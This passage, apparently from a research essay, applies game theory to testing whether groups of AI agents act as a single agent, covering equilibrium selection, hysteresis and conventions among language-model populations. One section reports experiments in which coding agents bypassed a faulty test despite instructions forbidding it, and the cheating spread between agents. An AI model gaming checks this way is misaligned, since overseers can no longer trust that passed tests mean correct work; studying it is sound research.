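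*Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) gives an exact condition for an equilibrium in behavioral policies to exist in two-player games where players forget only their own past actions. Such an equilibrium exists if and only if the version of the game in which nobody forgets anything has an equilibrium where the players don't use the extra memory. Bob's game fails this condition because, if Bob remembered which side he had submitted, he would confirm that side.

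Fox and colleagues distinguish forgetfulness like Bob's from absent-mindedness, where an agent doesn't know whether it has already made a decision. Their example is a driver who passes two identical motorway exits and can't tell which one she has reached. The first exit is worth 0, the second 4, and driving past both 1. She gets 0 if she always exits and 1 if she never does, but she averages 4/3 if she exits with probability 1/3 each time. Absent-mindedness can also leave a game without an equilibrium.

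This matters for trained systems because many of them apply one fixed rule at every time step and keep no memory. Such a system is absent-minded by Fox and colleagues' definition. They point out that games of unlimited length may have no equilibrium if agents must use rules of this kind.

### Shared plans and mediators

The game has an equilibrium again if players can choose a complete plan at random before it begins, which game theorists call a mixed policy. Bob could toss a coin to choose between "heads both times" and "tails both times". He would then never forfeit, and there would be an equilibrium in which both players are equally likely to show heads or tails. In the diagram, the coin becomes a new variable with arrows to both of Bob's decisions.

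To keep to the plan on game day, Bob needs something like a random seed that he can read at both decisions. A team of AI systems with a common goal and poor communication needs the same thing, since its members may not know what the others have done. Drawing a plan in advance would be worse for the driver than randomising at each exit, because she would do the same thing at both exits and could never get more than 1.

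Mixed policies don't guarantee a subgame perfect equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues extend a game like Bob's by adding two more agents. Once the forgetful agent draws a plan, its two decisions become correlated. That correlation opens a path in the diagram that makes the third agent's rule relevant to the fourth's. The fourth agent's best rule in one subgame is then the opposite of its best rule in another, and because it can't observe which subgame it is in, no rule is optimal in both.

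In a correlated equilibrium, agents can share a source of randomness. A mediator draws a joint plan and tells each agent its own part, and no agent can gain by doing something else. The clock that both schedulers could read works similarly. If it sends them both to A half the time and both to B the other half, average throughput after the slowdown is 0.75. By switching between the three equilibria in different proportions, the pair can get any average from 1/3 to 1. The shared randomness that guarantees an equilibrium in Bob's game therefore gives the schedulers a continuous range of possible answers instead of three.

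The timing of the mediator's advice can also matter. Fox and colleagues describe a job applicant, also called Alice, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and can send an employer one of two free signals. Neither signal proves that she is hard-working, because a lazy applicant can send either one just as easily. If the mediator gives its advice at the start, the employer never hires her in any correlated equilibrium, and she gets 0 while the employer gets 6.

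Now suppose the mediator waits until Alice knows her temperament. It picks one signal at random as a password and reveals it to Alice only if she is hard-working. It also advises the employer to hire anyone who gives the password. A lazy Alice guesses right half the time, so an applicant with the password is hard-working with probability 2/3, which makes her worth hiring. The applicant now gets 3.5 on average and the employer 6.5. A tester therefore needs to find out whether a group has a coordinator, what the coordinator knows, and when it sends its messages.

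### Signals missing from the diagram

The set of equilibria also depends on what information the agents can use when they choose. *Counterfactual Rationality* (Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim, 2025) proposes a "Causal Nash Equilibrium" for agents that can notice their first impulse and then follow it, ignore it or do the opposite. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, hidden circumstances such as the strength of the evidence affect both the payoffs and the prisoners' impulses.

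If the prisoners ignore their impulses, the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma in which both betray each other and get −1.9. Suppose they always misread their circumstances. They then get about −2.4 each if both follow their impulses, and 0 each if both do the opposite. Once opposing an impulse is an option, mutual betrayal is no longer an equilibrium, because a prisoner who alone switches to opposing impulses gets 0 instead of −1.9.

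Maiti and colleagues also describe prisoners who always read their circumstances correctly and get 0 each by following their impulses. An experimenter who only forced the prisoners to stay silent or betray would get the same table of payoffs in both cases. In *Learning in Causal Markov Games* (2026), Maiti and Bareinboim extend the idea to games with many rounds. They prove that two games can look identical under forced actions even though acting on impulse leaves everyone better off than the ordinary equilibrium in one game and worse off in the other. The gap can be arbitrarily large.

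A modeller could represent much of this in an ordinary MAID by adding the impulse as a variable that the agent observes before deciding. Maiti and colleagues accept that their games can be rewritten in a standard form, but argue that working out the payoffs requires the causal model. In either case, a tester who leaves out an internal signal that the system can use may calculate the wrong set of equilibria.

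### A single equilibrium can point to the wrong agent

Even when the set contains only one joint policy, the agent that changes its rule may not be the one whose situation changed. Take matching pennies again, with simpler payoffs and players who remember everything. Agent 1 gets 1 if the coins match, agent 2 gets 1 if they differ, and each gets 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both play heads half the time.

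Now suppose agent 1's prize for matching on heads triples and nothing else changes. If agent 2 plays heads with probability y, agent 1 expects 3y from heads and 1 − y from tails. It is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so y = 1/4. Agent 2's payoffs haven't changed, so agent 1 still has to play heads half the time to keep agent 2 indifferent.

| | Agent 1 plays heads | Agent 2 plays heads |
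|---|---|---|
| Before | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After tripling agent 1's prize for heads | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Only agent 1's goal has changed, but the only rule that has changed is agent 2's. If agent 1 played heads more often to win the larger prize, agent 2 would avoid heads altogether. In equilibrium, agent 2 avoids heads just often enough to cancel out the advantage of the larger prize. A tester who looked only at whose rule changed might classify agent 1 as a non-agent, like the rock.

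Testing agent 1 alone correctly shows the arrow from the prize to agent 1's rule, which the joint test misses. If the tester holds agent 2 at 1/2, agent 1 expects 1.5 from heads and 0.5 from tails, so it plays heads every time. There is no direct arrow from agent 1's prize to agent 2's rule, because agent 2's rule depends on that prize only through agent 1's rule.

The schedulers' randomised equilibrium works the same way. Both probabilities rose from 1/3 to 2/3 because the slowdown reduced both rewards. If it had reduced only the first scheduler's reward, only the second scheduler's probability would have changed.

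### Choosing a change that forces a move

These calculations suggest that the tester should choose a change that stops the group's current joint policy from being an equilibrium. If the old policy is still an equilibrium, keeping it is no evidence against agency, since a group of perfectly rational agents might keep it too.

For a pair of schedulers on A, a slowdown is not enough if it leaves a above zero. Suppose instead that jobs from the two schedulers corrupt each other on server A, so that a = −1.

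| | Reward from choosing A | Reward from choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Partner on A | −1 | 0 |
| Partner on B | 0 | 1 |

B is now better for each scheduler whatever its partner does, so "both on B" is the only equilibrium. A pair of best-responding schedulers on A therefore has to move. A gentler change would also work. The tester could leave a at 0.5 and arrange for a scheduler that uses B alone to get 0.6. Each scheduler would then prefer B even if its partner stayed on A.

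The right change depends on the group's starting behavior. Setting a to −1 is useless for testing a pair that already uses B, because B is still its best option. The tester would have to make B harmful to test that pair.

A change to the environment can force the joint policy to change without forcing every member to change its own rule. Suppose two schedulers both use server A, and the tester rewires the servers so that work gets done only when the schedulers use different ones. Staying together on A is no longer an equilibrium, but only one scheduler has to switch to B, and the other then does best by staying. Similarly, tripling agent 1's prize in matching pennies forces a change in the joint policy but not in agent 1's part of it. To assess a particular member with a joint test, the tester needs a change after which no equilibrium contains that member's old rule. For agent 1 in matching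 pennies, this means changing agent 2's prizes. In the server example, setting a to −1 works for both schedulers.

The tester also has to decide which kind of equilibrium to use. In the warehouse example, suppose robot one starts out moving quickly, and the chance that a patrol obstructs it rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Moving quickly under patrol is now worth 1. If robot two doesn't patrol after slow moves, moving slowly is worth 2, so robot one should slow down. But if robot two's rule is to patrol whatever happens, moving slowly is worth only 0.5, so robot one should keep moving quickly. The old policy then remains a Nash equilibrium, although it is not subgame perfect.

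Trained systems could easily end up in this position, since robot two may never have encountered a slow move in training. The tester should therefore check robot two's actual policy.

The tester doesn't need to find every equilibrium to apply the rule. Finding them all can be impractical for a large group. Fox and colleagues show that even deciding whether a game has an equilibrium in behavioral policies can take a huge amount of computation. To check whether a known joint policy is an equilibrium, the tester only has to determine whether any agent could do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. This can also be hard, but it becomes manageable when the diagram is close to a tree and each agent has few decisions that depend on few observations.

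With trained systems, the tester can use the freezing method described earlier, but with a fresh learner in each position in turn. If one of these learners gets clearly more reward than the policy it replaced, the old joint policy is no longer an equilibrium. Using a fresh learner keeps this check separate from whether the original system can adapt. As in Diplomacy, failing to find an improvement is less conclusive than finding one.

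When a = −1, a scheduler that leaves A while the other stays raises its reward from −1 to 0. If the pair knows about the change and still stays on A after plenty of training, both schedulers are passing up a large and easy gain.

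## Finding what selects one response

The owner of the servers may refuse to allow a change as drastic as setting a to −1. If the tester can only make the slowdown to a = 0.5, "both on A" and "both on B" are still equilibria, and the tester must find out what selects between them to predict what the pair will do. Game theorists call this problem equilibrium selection. The agents may follow a rule for choosing among equilibria, or the outcome may depend on how they learn and where they start.

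### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published the best-known theory of equilibrium selection in 1988, based on payoff dominance and risk dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every agent gets more from it. Risk dominance accounts for how much an agent loses if it wrongly predicts the other agent's action. In a symmetric game with two agents and two actions, risk dominance selects the action that does better against a partner who is equally likely to take either.

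The two rules select the same outcome for the schedulers. When a is above 1, "both on A" has the higher payoff, and A is also the safer choice because it is the best response to a partner that picks at random. If both schedulers follow either rule, and each knows that the other does, the slowdown moves them from A to B.

Payoff dominance and risk dominance can select different equilibria in a stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Each gets 4 if both hunt stag, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0. Hunting hare brings 3 whatever the other does. "Both stag" and "both hare" are stable equilibria. Payoff dominance selects "both stag" because 4 is more than 3. Risk dominance selects "both hare" because, against a partner who picks at random, stag brings 2 on average and hare brings 3.

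A tester who raises the reward for a joint stag hunt would therefore see different responses from hunters who follow different rules.

| Reward for a joint stag hunt | Payoff dominance | Risk dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | hare | hare |
| 4 | stag | hare |
| 7 | stag | stag |

Hunters who follow payoff dominance switch when the reward rises from 2 to 4, while hunters who follow risk dominance don't switch until it passes 6. If the tester stopped at 4, the second group would seem not to care about the reward. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when the rules conflict, but they were proposing how ideally rational players should choose, and a trained system may follow neither rule.

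### Small private errors

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that a little uncertainty can select an equilibrium even if nobody follows a selection rule. They called the resulting models global games. Suppose the two hunters don't know the exact reward s for hunting stag together. Each has a private estimate with a small error, and before getting it, each considered a wide range of values about equally likely.

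1. A hunter whose estimate is clearly below 3 hunts hare, since even a successful stag hunt would be worth less.
2. A hunter whose estimate is just above 3 knows that the partner's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher. There is then roughly an even chance that the partner hunts hare, which makes stag worth about 1.5 at most. This hunter also chooses hare.
3. Both hunters can work this out, so the estimate below which they choose hare moves up. The argument repeats until stag is worth 3 even if the partner hunts hare half the time, which happens at s = 6.

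With a true reward of 4 and small errors, both hunters therefore choose hare. The private errors select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

For the schedulers, the argument starts from negative values of a, where B is better whatever the partner does, and extends upward to a = 1, so it selects "both on B" after the slowdown. It can't select "both on A" when a = 2 in this example, because no value of a makes A worth choosing against a partner that is certain to use B. To change that, we would have to assume that a very fast server A could do useful work for a single scheduler.

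This is a reason for the tester to be careful about announcements. If both schedulers read the same notice saying that a = 0.5, and each knows that the other has read it, there are no private errors and both equilibria remain. But if each scheduler measures the server itself, small differences between their measurements may be enough to select B. However, each repetition of the argument raises the cutoff by only about the size of the error, so when errors are very small, the agents have to reason through many steps.

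### Learning from different starting points

Many AI systems reach their policies by trial and error, with no explicit reasoning about equilibria. A standard model of this process is replicator dynamics, in which an action becomes more common when it earns more than the average. Imagine a large population of schedulers that meet in random pairs, and let x be the share that use A. A scheduler on A earns ax on average and one on B earns 1 − x, so the share on A changes at the rate

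x(1 − x)[(1 + a)x − 1].

The share rises if x is above 1/(1 + a) and falls if x is below it. The same threshold determined one scheduler's best response to a fixed partner. It is 1/3 when a = 2 and 2/3 when a = 0.5.

| Share on A at the start | Where learning ends, a = 2 | Where learning ends, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | all on B | all on B |
| 50% | all on A | all on B |
| 80% | all on A | all on A |
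| 100% | all on A | all on A |

Suppose the population has settled on A and the server then slows down. If engineers discard the old policies and retrain from a 50/50 start, the new population ends up on B. If they instead keep training the existing schedulers, which all use A, the population stays on A. The environment changes in the same way in both cases, but a tester would report adaptation only in the first.

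Kenton and colleagues measure a mechanism only after learning has converged. This is enough for the mouse, because any competent learning process ends with the mouse going to the more promising side, but the result for the schedulers depends on where learning began. Kenton and colleagues also assume that the procedure for measuring each variable is specified, so a tester could make the starting point part of that procedure. The test would then have a definite answer, but that answer would describe the group together with a way of training it.

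A tester who retrains from random starting points should use the same ones before and after the change. Suppose the starting share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If every run gets its own random start, then between a run at a = 2 and a run at a = 0.5 the result moves from A to B with probability 4/9, stays the same with probability 4/9, and moves the wrong way, from B to A, with probability 1/9. If both runs start from the same share, the result moves from A to B with probability 1/3 and never moves from B to A.

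Rare mistakes can also move a population out of a bad equilibrium. After the slowdown, about a third of the schedulers would have to switch to B by mistake at the same time for the rest to leave A, whereas a move from B back to A would take about two thirds. In the long run, the population therefore spends nearly all its time on B, which theorists call stochastically stable. But with thirty schedulers that each make a mistake once in a hundred rounds, the chance of leaving A is less than one in a trillion per round, so no practical test would last long enough to observe it.

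Groups of language models can also change through a kind of selection. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which twelve copies of a model repeatedly decided how much to give one another. The higher-scoring half survived each game, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among copies of GPT-4o. The outcomes may have differed because the models started with different strategies or because they revised them differently.

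### Noisy choice

Real systems don't always take the better action, especially when the difference in reward is small. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium allows for this. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) sets out the usual version, in which each agent makes a logit response. The precision, λ, determines how strongly reward differences affect an agent's choices. At λ = 0, the agent picks at random, and as λ grows, its choices approach best responses.

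If a scheduler's partner picks A with probability q, the scheduler picks A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−λ[(1 + a)q − 1])).

A logit response is always a single probability, even when the two actions are equally good. In equilibrium, each scheduler's probability is the logit response to the other's. Because each scheduler is more likely to use A when its partner is more likely to, the two probabilities must be equal. Solving numerically gives the following probabilities of using A.

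| Precision | a = 2 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.01, 0.27 or 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.00, 0.31 or 1.00 | 0.00, 0.73 or 0.99 |

At precision 1, there is one solution before the slowdown and one after it, so the test has a definite answer. The schedulers use A less once it is worth less. The solution is unique because neither scheduler reacts strongly to the other, so the pair now meets Dadgostari and Nazemi's contraction condition. But the noise often leads one scheduler to use A while the other uses B, and average throughput after the slowdown is only 0.44, less than half of what they would get if both used B.

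At precision 5, the pair can settle on A or B before the slowdown. (The solution at 0.27 is unstable, so a small disturbance would push the pair away from it.) After the slowdown, only B is left, so a pair that was using A has to move. It could have stayed if both schedulers always chose best responses. At precision 10, a pair can again stay on A.

Repairing the server doesn't reverse the move at precision 5. As a falls from 2, the pair leaves A at about 0.58. When a returns to 2, using B almost all the time is still a solution, so the pair stays there. The pair would go back only if server A sped up until a was about 10. Physicists and economists call this dependence on past conditions hysteresis. A tester who only lowered a would conclude that the schedulers respond to its value, while one who began after the slowdown and raised a from 0.5 to 2 would see almost no response.

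Changing the amount of noise can have the same effect. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) gives an example with two Q-learners and two equilibria, one paying them 10 and 2 and the other 5 and 4. A hypothetical intervention makes one learner's choices noisier until only one equilibrium remains, then slowly reduces the noise to its original level. Play ends at a different equilibrium from the one where it began, even though every setting is the same as before. According to *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010), small outside disturbances can also push players over the edge of such a region if they are already close to it.

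Gradually reducing the noise can also select an equilibrium. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* notes that in games like the schedulers', we reach the risk-dominant equilibrium if we start at precision 0, where both actions are equally likely, and follow the solution as precision rises. For a = 2, the probability of using A rises from 0.5 through 0.80 to 1, and for a = 0.5 it falls from 0.5 through 0.40 to 0. Training from scratch often follows a similar course, since new policies are close to random and favor one action more strongly as they learn. Training that continues from a settled policy skips the noisy stage.

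Precision also complicates the control in which the tester multiplies all the payoffs by the same factor. Multiplying both throughputs by 10 has the same effect on a logit responder as raising its precision from 1 to 10. A noisy but goal-directed system may therefore change its behavior under this control. The tester can allow for this by first measuring how sharply each scheduler responds to a fixed partner.

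### Carrying past play into a changed world

Hammond and colleagues give two principles for using knowledge of past play, and these correspond loosely to the two ways of training. The simplicity principle resembles retraining from scratch, and the closest possible world principle resembles continued training.

Recomputing everything can discard information that still holds. Suppose another pair of schedulers, unconnected to server A, has to choose between servers C and D and has settled on C. If we ask what would have happened had A been slow, under the simplicity principle we solve both games again, so the other pair could be on D. Under the closest possible world principle, the pair stays on C, which is surely right. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but use the simplicity principle because it fits better with earlier work on cyclic models, and because tracing the effects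 of a change is complicated when rules depend on one another and more than one response may be rational.

The other pair stays put, but the schedulers on A may not, because the slowdown can affect their rules. For such cases, Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman (2026) propose a rule called status-quo inertia in *Changing the Game*. Under this rule, agents keep the old equilibrium if it is still an equilibrium after the change.

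In their example, two players who both use an old action get 3 each, and they would get 5 each if both switched to a new one. A player who switches alone gets 1. Under status-quo inertia, a tax of less than 2 on the old action doesn't change what either player does, because a player who keeps using it still gets more than 1. Banning the old action ends the equilibrium and forces both players to switch.

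Under this rule, a pair of schedulers on A stays there for every positive value of a. The paper offers the rule as a simple stand-in for habits, sunk costs and shared expectations, and uses its historical cases to illustrate the rule, not to test it. A tester could check it by slowing the server in small steps. A pair that follows status-quo inertia would stay on A until a fell below zero, while a pair that follows payoff dominance would leave at a = 1.

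### Conventions among language models

Experiments on groups of language models have found several stable states and a strong dependence on the past. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 copies of a model played a naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five games, and its prompt did not mention a wider group.

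With each of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter. The letter varied between runs, but some letters won far more often than others. The experimenters looked for the source of this bias in games with only two letters, Q and M. On its first move, Llama-3.1-70B chose them about equally often. After a match, it nearly always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch, it nearly always switched. But its responses to longer histories favored M, and this bias decided the group's choice. Testing only the agents' first moves would have missed it. An agent that played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

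To test how stable each convention was, Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always used the other. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. This is good evidence of two stable states in most of the models. In Llama-3.1-70B, however, agreement on the weaker letter broke down even without the added agents, so the group had only one stable state for that pair of letters.

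Later work found even larger asymmetries. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Indirect tipping* that a committed minority of 3% could move a group of agents running a DeepSeek model from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. For some pairs of words in groups running a Llama model, even a tiny committed minority destroyed agreement on either word, and no minority of any size could establish lasting agreement on the other. Such a group has no settled response for a tester to measure. Chance also matters less in larger groups, so a tester may get more consistent results from them.

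How firmly groups hold a convention varies widely between models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that two models abandoned an established convention when 20% of agents were committed to another, and five did so only at 30% or more. Two kept the convention at every share tested, and two others never formed one.

Critics argue that the naming-game results could reflect data leakage, meaning that the models may have seen this kind of game in their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that more work is needed. Leakage wouldn't undo the finding that a group can hold either convention, but it would make the group's response to new payoffs harder to predict, since a model repeating a familiar pattern might ignore them. *In Search of Machine Normativity*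 raises a related concern, that instructions and training determine what a language model treats as at stake, rather than an explicit payoff from the experimenter.

### A group that stays where it was pushed

The clearest demonstration of hysteresis comes from an experiment without payoffs. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of 50 language-model agents two opposing opinions. One agent at a time saw all the others' opinions and then stated its own. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

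Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted almost all the responses. If m is the majority's lead, running from −1 to 1, an agent chooses the first opinion with probability

½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Here β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h is its own leaning. This is the logit response in another notation. In the schedulers' game, h corresponds to (a − 1)/(a + 1), so the slowdown from a = 2 to a = 0.5 is like changing h from 1/3 to −1/3. A group can have two stable states if β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough.

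More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% did for the ChatGPT model. On one question about gender policy, Gemma groups that started evenly divided always ended up on the same side, but when nearly all the agents started on the other side, nearly all the groups stayed there. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, every group ended up favoring renewables, whatever its starting opinions.

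De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents were enough to move a group of 50 to the other side, and it stayed there after they were removed. On energy, the group returned to its original opinion even after they had added 225. They also raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents in steps, and found that the same number could occur with opposite majorities, depending on which side had been stronger before. So these groups have several stable states, and which one a group is in depends on its history. But the experiment varied social pressure, so it doesn't show what a group would do if one option became more valuable.

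### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can influence each other very strongly even when the group has no more than one stable state. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents wrote code for problems with one faulty test. Correct code always failed that test, and the instructions forbade agents from getting around it. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault.

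When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each, with no submission marked as accepted. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

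The experimenter assigned the planted cheats, so this is strong evidence that one agent's behavior affects another's. It is much weaker evidence of two stable states. Cheating in the networks was still rising when the first problem ended, so 30% isn't a stable level. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. An established convention of cheating would have been more likely to persist.

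Honest behavior may not have been stable in the teams either. In one experiment, Vaid varied how many accepted cheats appeared in the record. When the record showed none, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, and a single accepted cheat raised that to 86%. At those rates, a team of four honest agents has about a 31% chance of producing at least one cheat in the next round, and most of the team would then copy it. This suggests that there is only one stable state, with a lot of cheating, and that some teams take longer to reach it than others.

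The payoffs also differ from those of the schedulers. A scheduler gains from using A only if its partner does too, while code that exploits the faulty test passes whatever the teammates submit. Vaid suggests that a teammate's cheat gives other agents permission, or shows them a method that works. Cheating could spread in either way without being a coordination game. To show two stable states, an experimenter would have to start some teams honest and others cheating, give them the same instructions and problems, remove the planted agents, and find that both kinds of team stay as they are.

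### Names, lists and messages

Agents that need to coordinate can use anything they all notice, such as an option's name, even if it has no effect on their rewards. When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on the letter A, which individual agents already preferred. A pair of language models might therefore favor server A because of its name. The tester can check by swapping the servers' names in half the runs.

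The order of a list can also help agents settle on one option. In the *Benchmarking* experiments, agents still agreed on a name when each saw the same options in a different order, but they took longer. Randomising the order separately for each agent removes this cue.

Messages have a larger effect. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) compared pairs of models that could talk before choosing with pairs that couldn't. Talking didn't change the payoffs, but it raised the use of one action by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game, and raised average rewards. Qwen and Granite moved strongly towards that action in every game, while Falcon and Gemma changed little in two of the games because they already chose it most of the time.

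The tester's notice can act as a signal of this kind. "Server A has slowed down" gives both schedulers the new value of a, but it also singles out A, and each scheduler may expect the other to react by avoiding it. The tester could send some pairs a notice that mentions A just as prominently but reports a trivial change, such as a fall in a from 2 to 1.9. If these pairs also move to B, the wording may be selecting the equilibrium, since B is still the worse choice.

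### Steering a group to the wanted equilibrium

Someone outside the group can also select the response. In *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose fixing an AI agent's policy in advance so that the people who respond to it reach the equilibrium they want.

In their example, a robot can cook or help take out the trash, and a person can take out the trash or hire outside help. Each gets 2 if they take out the trash together and 0 for trying it without the other. The robot gets 1 for cooking, and the person gets 1 for hiring help. There are two equilibria, one where they take out the trash together and one where the robot cooks and the person hires help. Risk dominance doesn't favor either one, because each option is worth 1 on average against a partner who picks at random. If the person knows the robot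 will help with the trash, the person does best to join in.

In a larger problem, the right policy may be hard to guess, so Liu and colleagues search for one. Their algorithm samples a policy for the AI agent, estimates how likely the wanted outcome is once the others have responded, and shifts its sampling towards policies that make that outcome more likely. They tried it in simple grid worlds and in dialogues between language models, and report encouraging results. The estimate requires a probability for each equilibrium, which best-response reasoning doesn't provide, so somebody has to assume or measure it.

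An engineer could hold the first scheduler on B after the slowdown, wait for the second to follow, and then release the first. Both would stay on B without further help, although only the engineer had responded to the fall in a. A tester who finds that a group moved to the better equilibrium should therefore check whether a person or another program was steering it.

### Measuring the tipping point

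The mechanism-change test requires changing the payoffs after a group has settled on a convention, and none of these experiments with language models does that. Ashery and colleagues kept the payoffs at +100 and −50 throughout and suggested unequal payoffs for later work. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) changes the opponent's strategy partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma but keeps the payoffs the same. The models adapted to the change, but more slowly than people did.

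The method of adding committed agents would be easy to adapt. Suppose 24 schedulers meet in random pairs and have all settled on A. The tester replaces some of them with simple programs that always use B. Each remaining scheduler does better by switching to B once programs make up more than a/(1 + a) of its possible partners. That takes 16 programs when a = 2 and 8 when a = 0.5.

The test can therefore detect a response to the slowdown even in a group that stays on A. If it took 16 programs to move the group off A before the slowdown and takes only 8 after it, the members are responding to A's value, even though they never left A on their own. Language models may have a built-in preference for one of the servers, which would shift both numbers, so the tester should look at the difference between them. The tester should also start each trial with a fresh copy of the settled group, because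 a group that has left A once may not return.

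## Deciding whether the group has a decision rule

After the slowdown, a settled population of 24 schedulers may stay on A even though 8 committed agents are now enough to move it, down from 16. Its members are clearly responding to the change, but this doesn't show that the population, like the mouse, has a response of its own.

For that it needs a collective decision rule, which is a function that gives one joint policy for each way the environment might work. If E is the set of environments under discussion, the rule is

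f(e) = (π₁, π₂, …, πₙ) for every e in E,

where πᵢ is the policy of member i. The group must have a joint response in every one of these environments, and only one. Each member must also be able to carry out its part using only what it observes.

Bob's pair has no joint response, because he forgets which side of the coin he submitted, while the schedulers have too many. The requirement about observation is easier to overlook. Suppose that a is 2 on half of all days and 0.5 on the others, and only the first scheduler can see which kind of day it is. Using A on good days and B on bad ones would give an average throughput of 1.5, but the second scheduler can't follow that plan. The first does best to match whatever the second uses, so they average 1.25 if the second always uses A and 1 if it always uses B. Randomising doesn't raise the average above 1.25. Even a perfectly coordinated pair would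 therefore use A every day, and a tester watching for a switch to B on bad days wouldn't see one.

Having a decision rule is also different from adapting. Two rocks have a rule in this formal sense, since they do the same thing in every environment, but they never adapt. The schedulers can adapt without having a complete rule:

| Value of a | One controller with both job streams | Two separate schedulers |
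|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | both on A, both on B, or both randomising |
| 0.5 | B | both on A, both on B, or both randomising |
| −1 | B | both on B |

If a pair leaves A when a falls to −1, we know that it adapts, but we can't infer what it would do at a = 0.5. This is because best-responding schedulers have a defined response when a is below zero but not when it is above zero. The controller has a defined response at every value of a except a = 1, where there is a tie. Treating the two schedulers as one agent therefore assumes that they can coordinate, which is what the tester needs to find out.

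### Merging agents that share a goal

Kenton and colleagues' algorithm assigns all decisions that serve the same utility variable to one agent. Their example of how this can fail is an assistance game, in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it doesn't know. The human and the robot each make two decisions, but the human knows the preferences and the robot sees only what the human has done. Because the human and the robot share one utility, the algorithm gives all four decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues count this as an error, although they believe the graph of mechanisms is correct up to that point. The game breaks their assumption that no utility links the decisions of different agents.

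Agents can share a goal without sharing a plan for reaching it. Suppose a robot is fetching a drink for a human who wants either tea or coffee and can communicate only by pointing left or right. "Left means tea" works as well as "left means coffee", provided the human and the robot use the same code. A single agent that knew the preference and controlled the robot would fetch the right drink without needing a code.

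Kenton and colleagues suggest separating such agents by sufficient recall, which requires the relevance graph among one agent's decision rules to have no cycle. This would work for the assistance game. The robot's best way to interpret the human depends on the human's rule, and the human's best rule depends on how the robot interprets the human, so treating the two as one agent would create a cycle. The condition would also separate two schedulers that shared one reward.

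But counting agents by sufficient recall would split the forgetful movie star in two, although he is one person. It would also count the two schedulers as one agent if the second could see the first's choice, even if different companies had built them. Sufficient recall therefore doesn't settle how many separate systems there are. It shows whether the decisions can be worked out one after another, without any need to coordinate, which may be more useful when judging a group's response.

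Counting by utilities can also overcount agents. If one person runs two unrelated businesses, the algorithm finds two agents.

### Describing the group more coarsely

A tester can also merge systems by leaving out the variables that connect them. Kenton and colleagues' detailed diagram of the actor-critic system has two agents. The actor follows the critic's ratings, and the critic loses utility when its rating of the chosen action is wrong. Their coarser diagram has a single agent that chooses an action to obtain a reward, and they consider both diagrams accurate.

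The coarse diagram is useful because the actor and critic together are plainly trying to influence the reward, and a diagram with the critic as the only agent can hide this. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had raised the case of such a diagram, in which the actor is part of the critic's environment. The standard analysis of that diagram concludes that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, and Kenton and colleagues reject this conclusion.

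However, the coarse diagram reliably predicts how the system adapts only if the two parts respond to a change as one agent would, and the model doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one action gives a reward of 2 and another gives 1. The critic rates both correctly, and the actor takes the first. Now the second action's reward rises to 3. Because the actor never takes that action, the critic isn't penalized for still rating it at 1, and the actor follows the ratings and keeps taking the first. Neither can gain by changing only its own rule, yet the system gets 2 when it could get 3.

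Reinforcement learning systems usually avoid this by occasionally trying random actions, which lets the critic learn to rate them all correctly. The actor then moves to the action with a reward of 3. So whether the actor and the critic behave as one agent can depend on how much the system explores during training.

### Potential games

Some games resemble a single optimisation problem even when the players have different goals. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley analysed them in 1996 as potential games. In the simplest kind, there is one function Φ of all the players' actions that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action.

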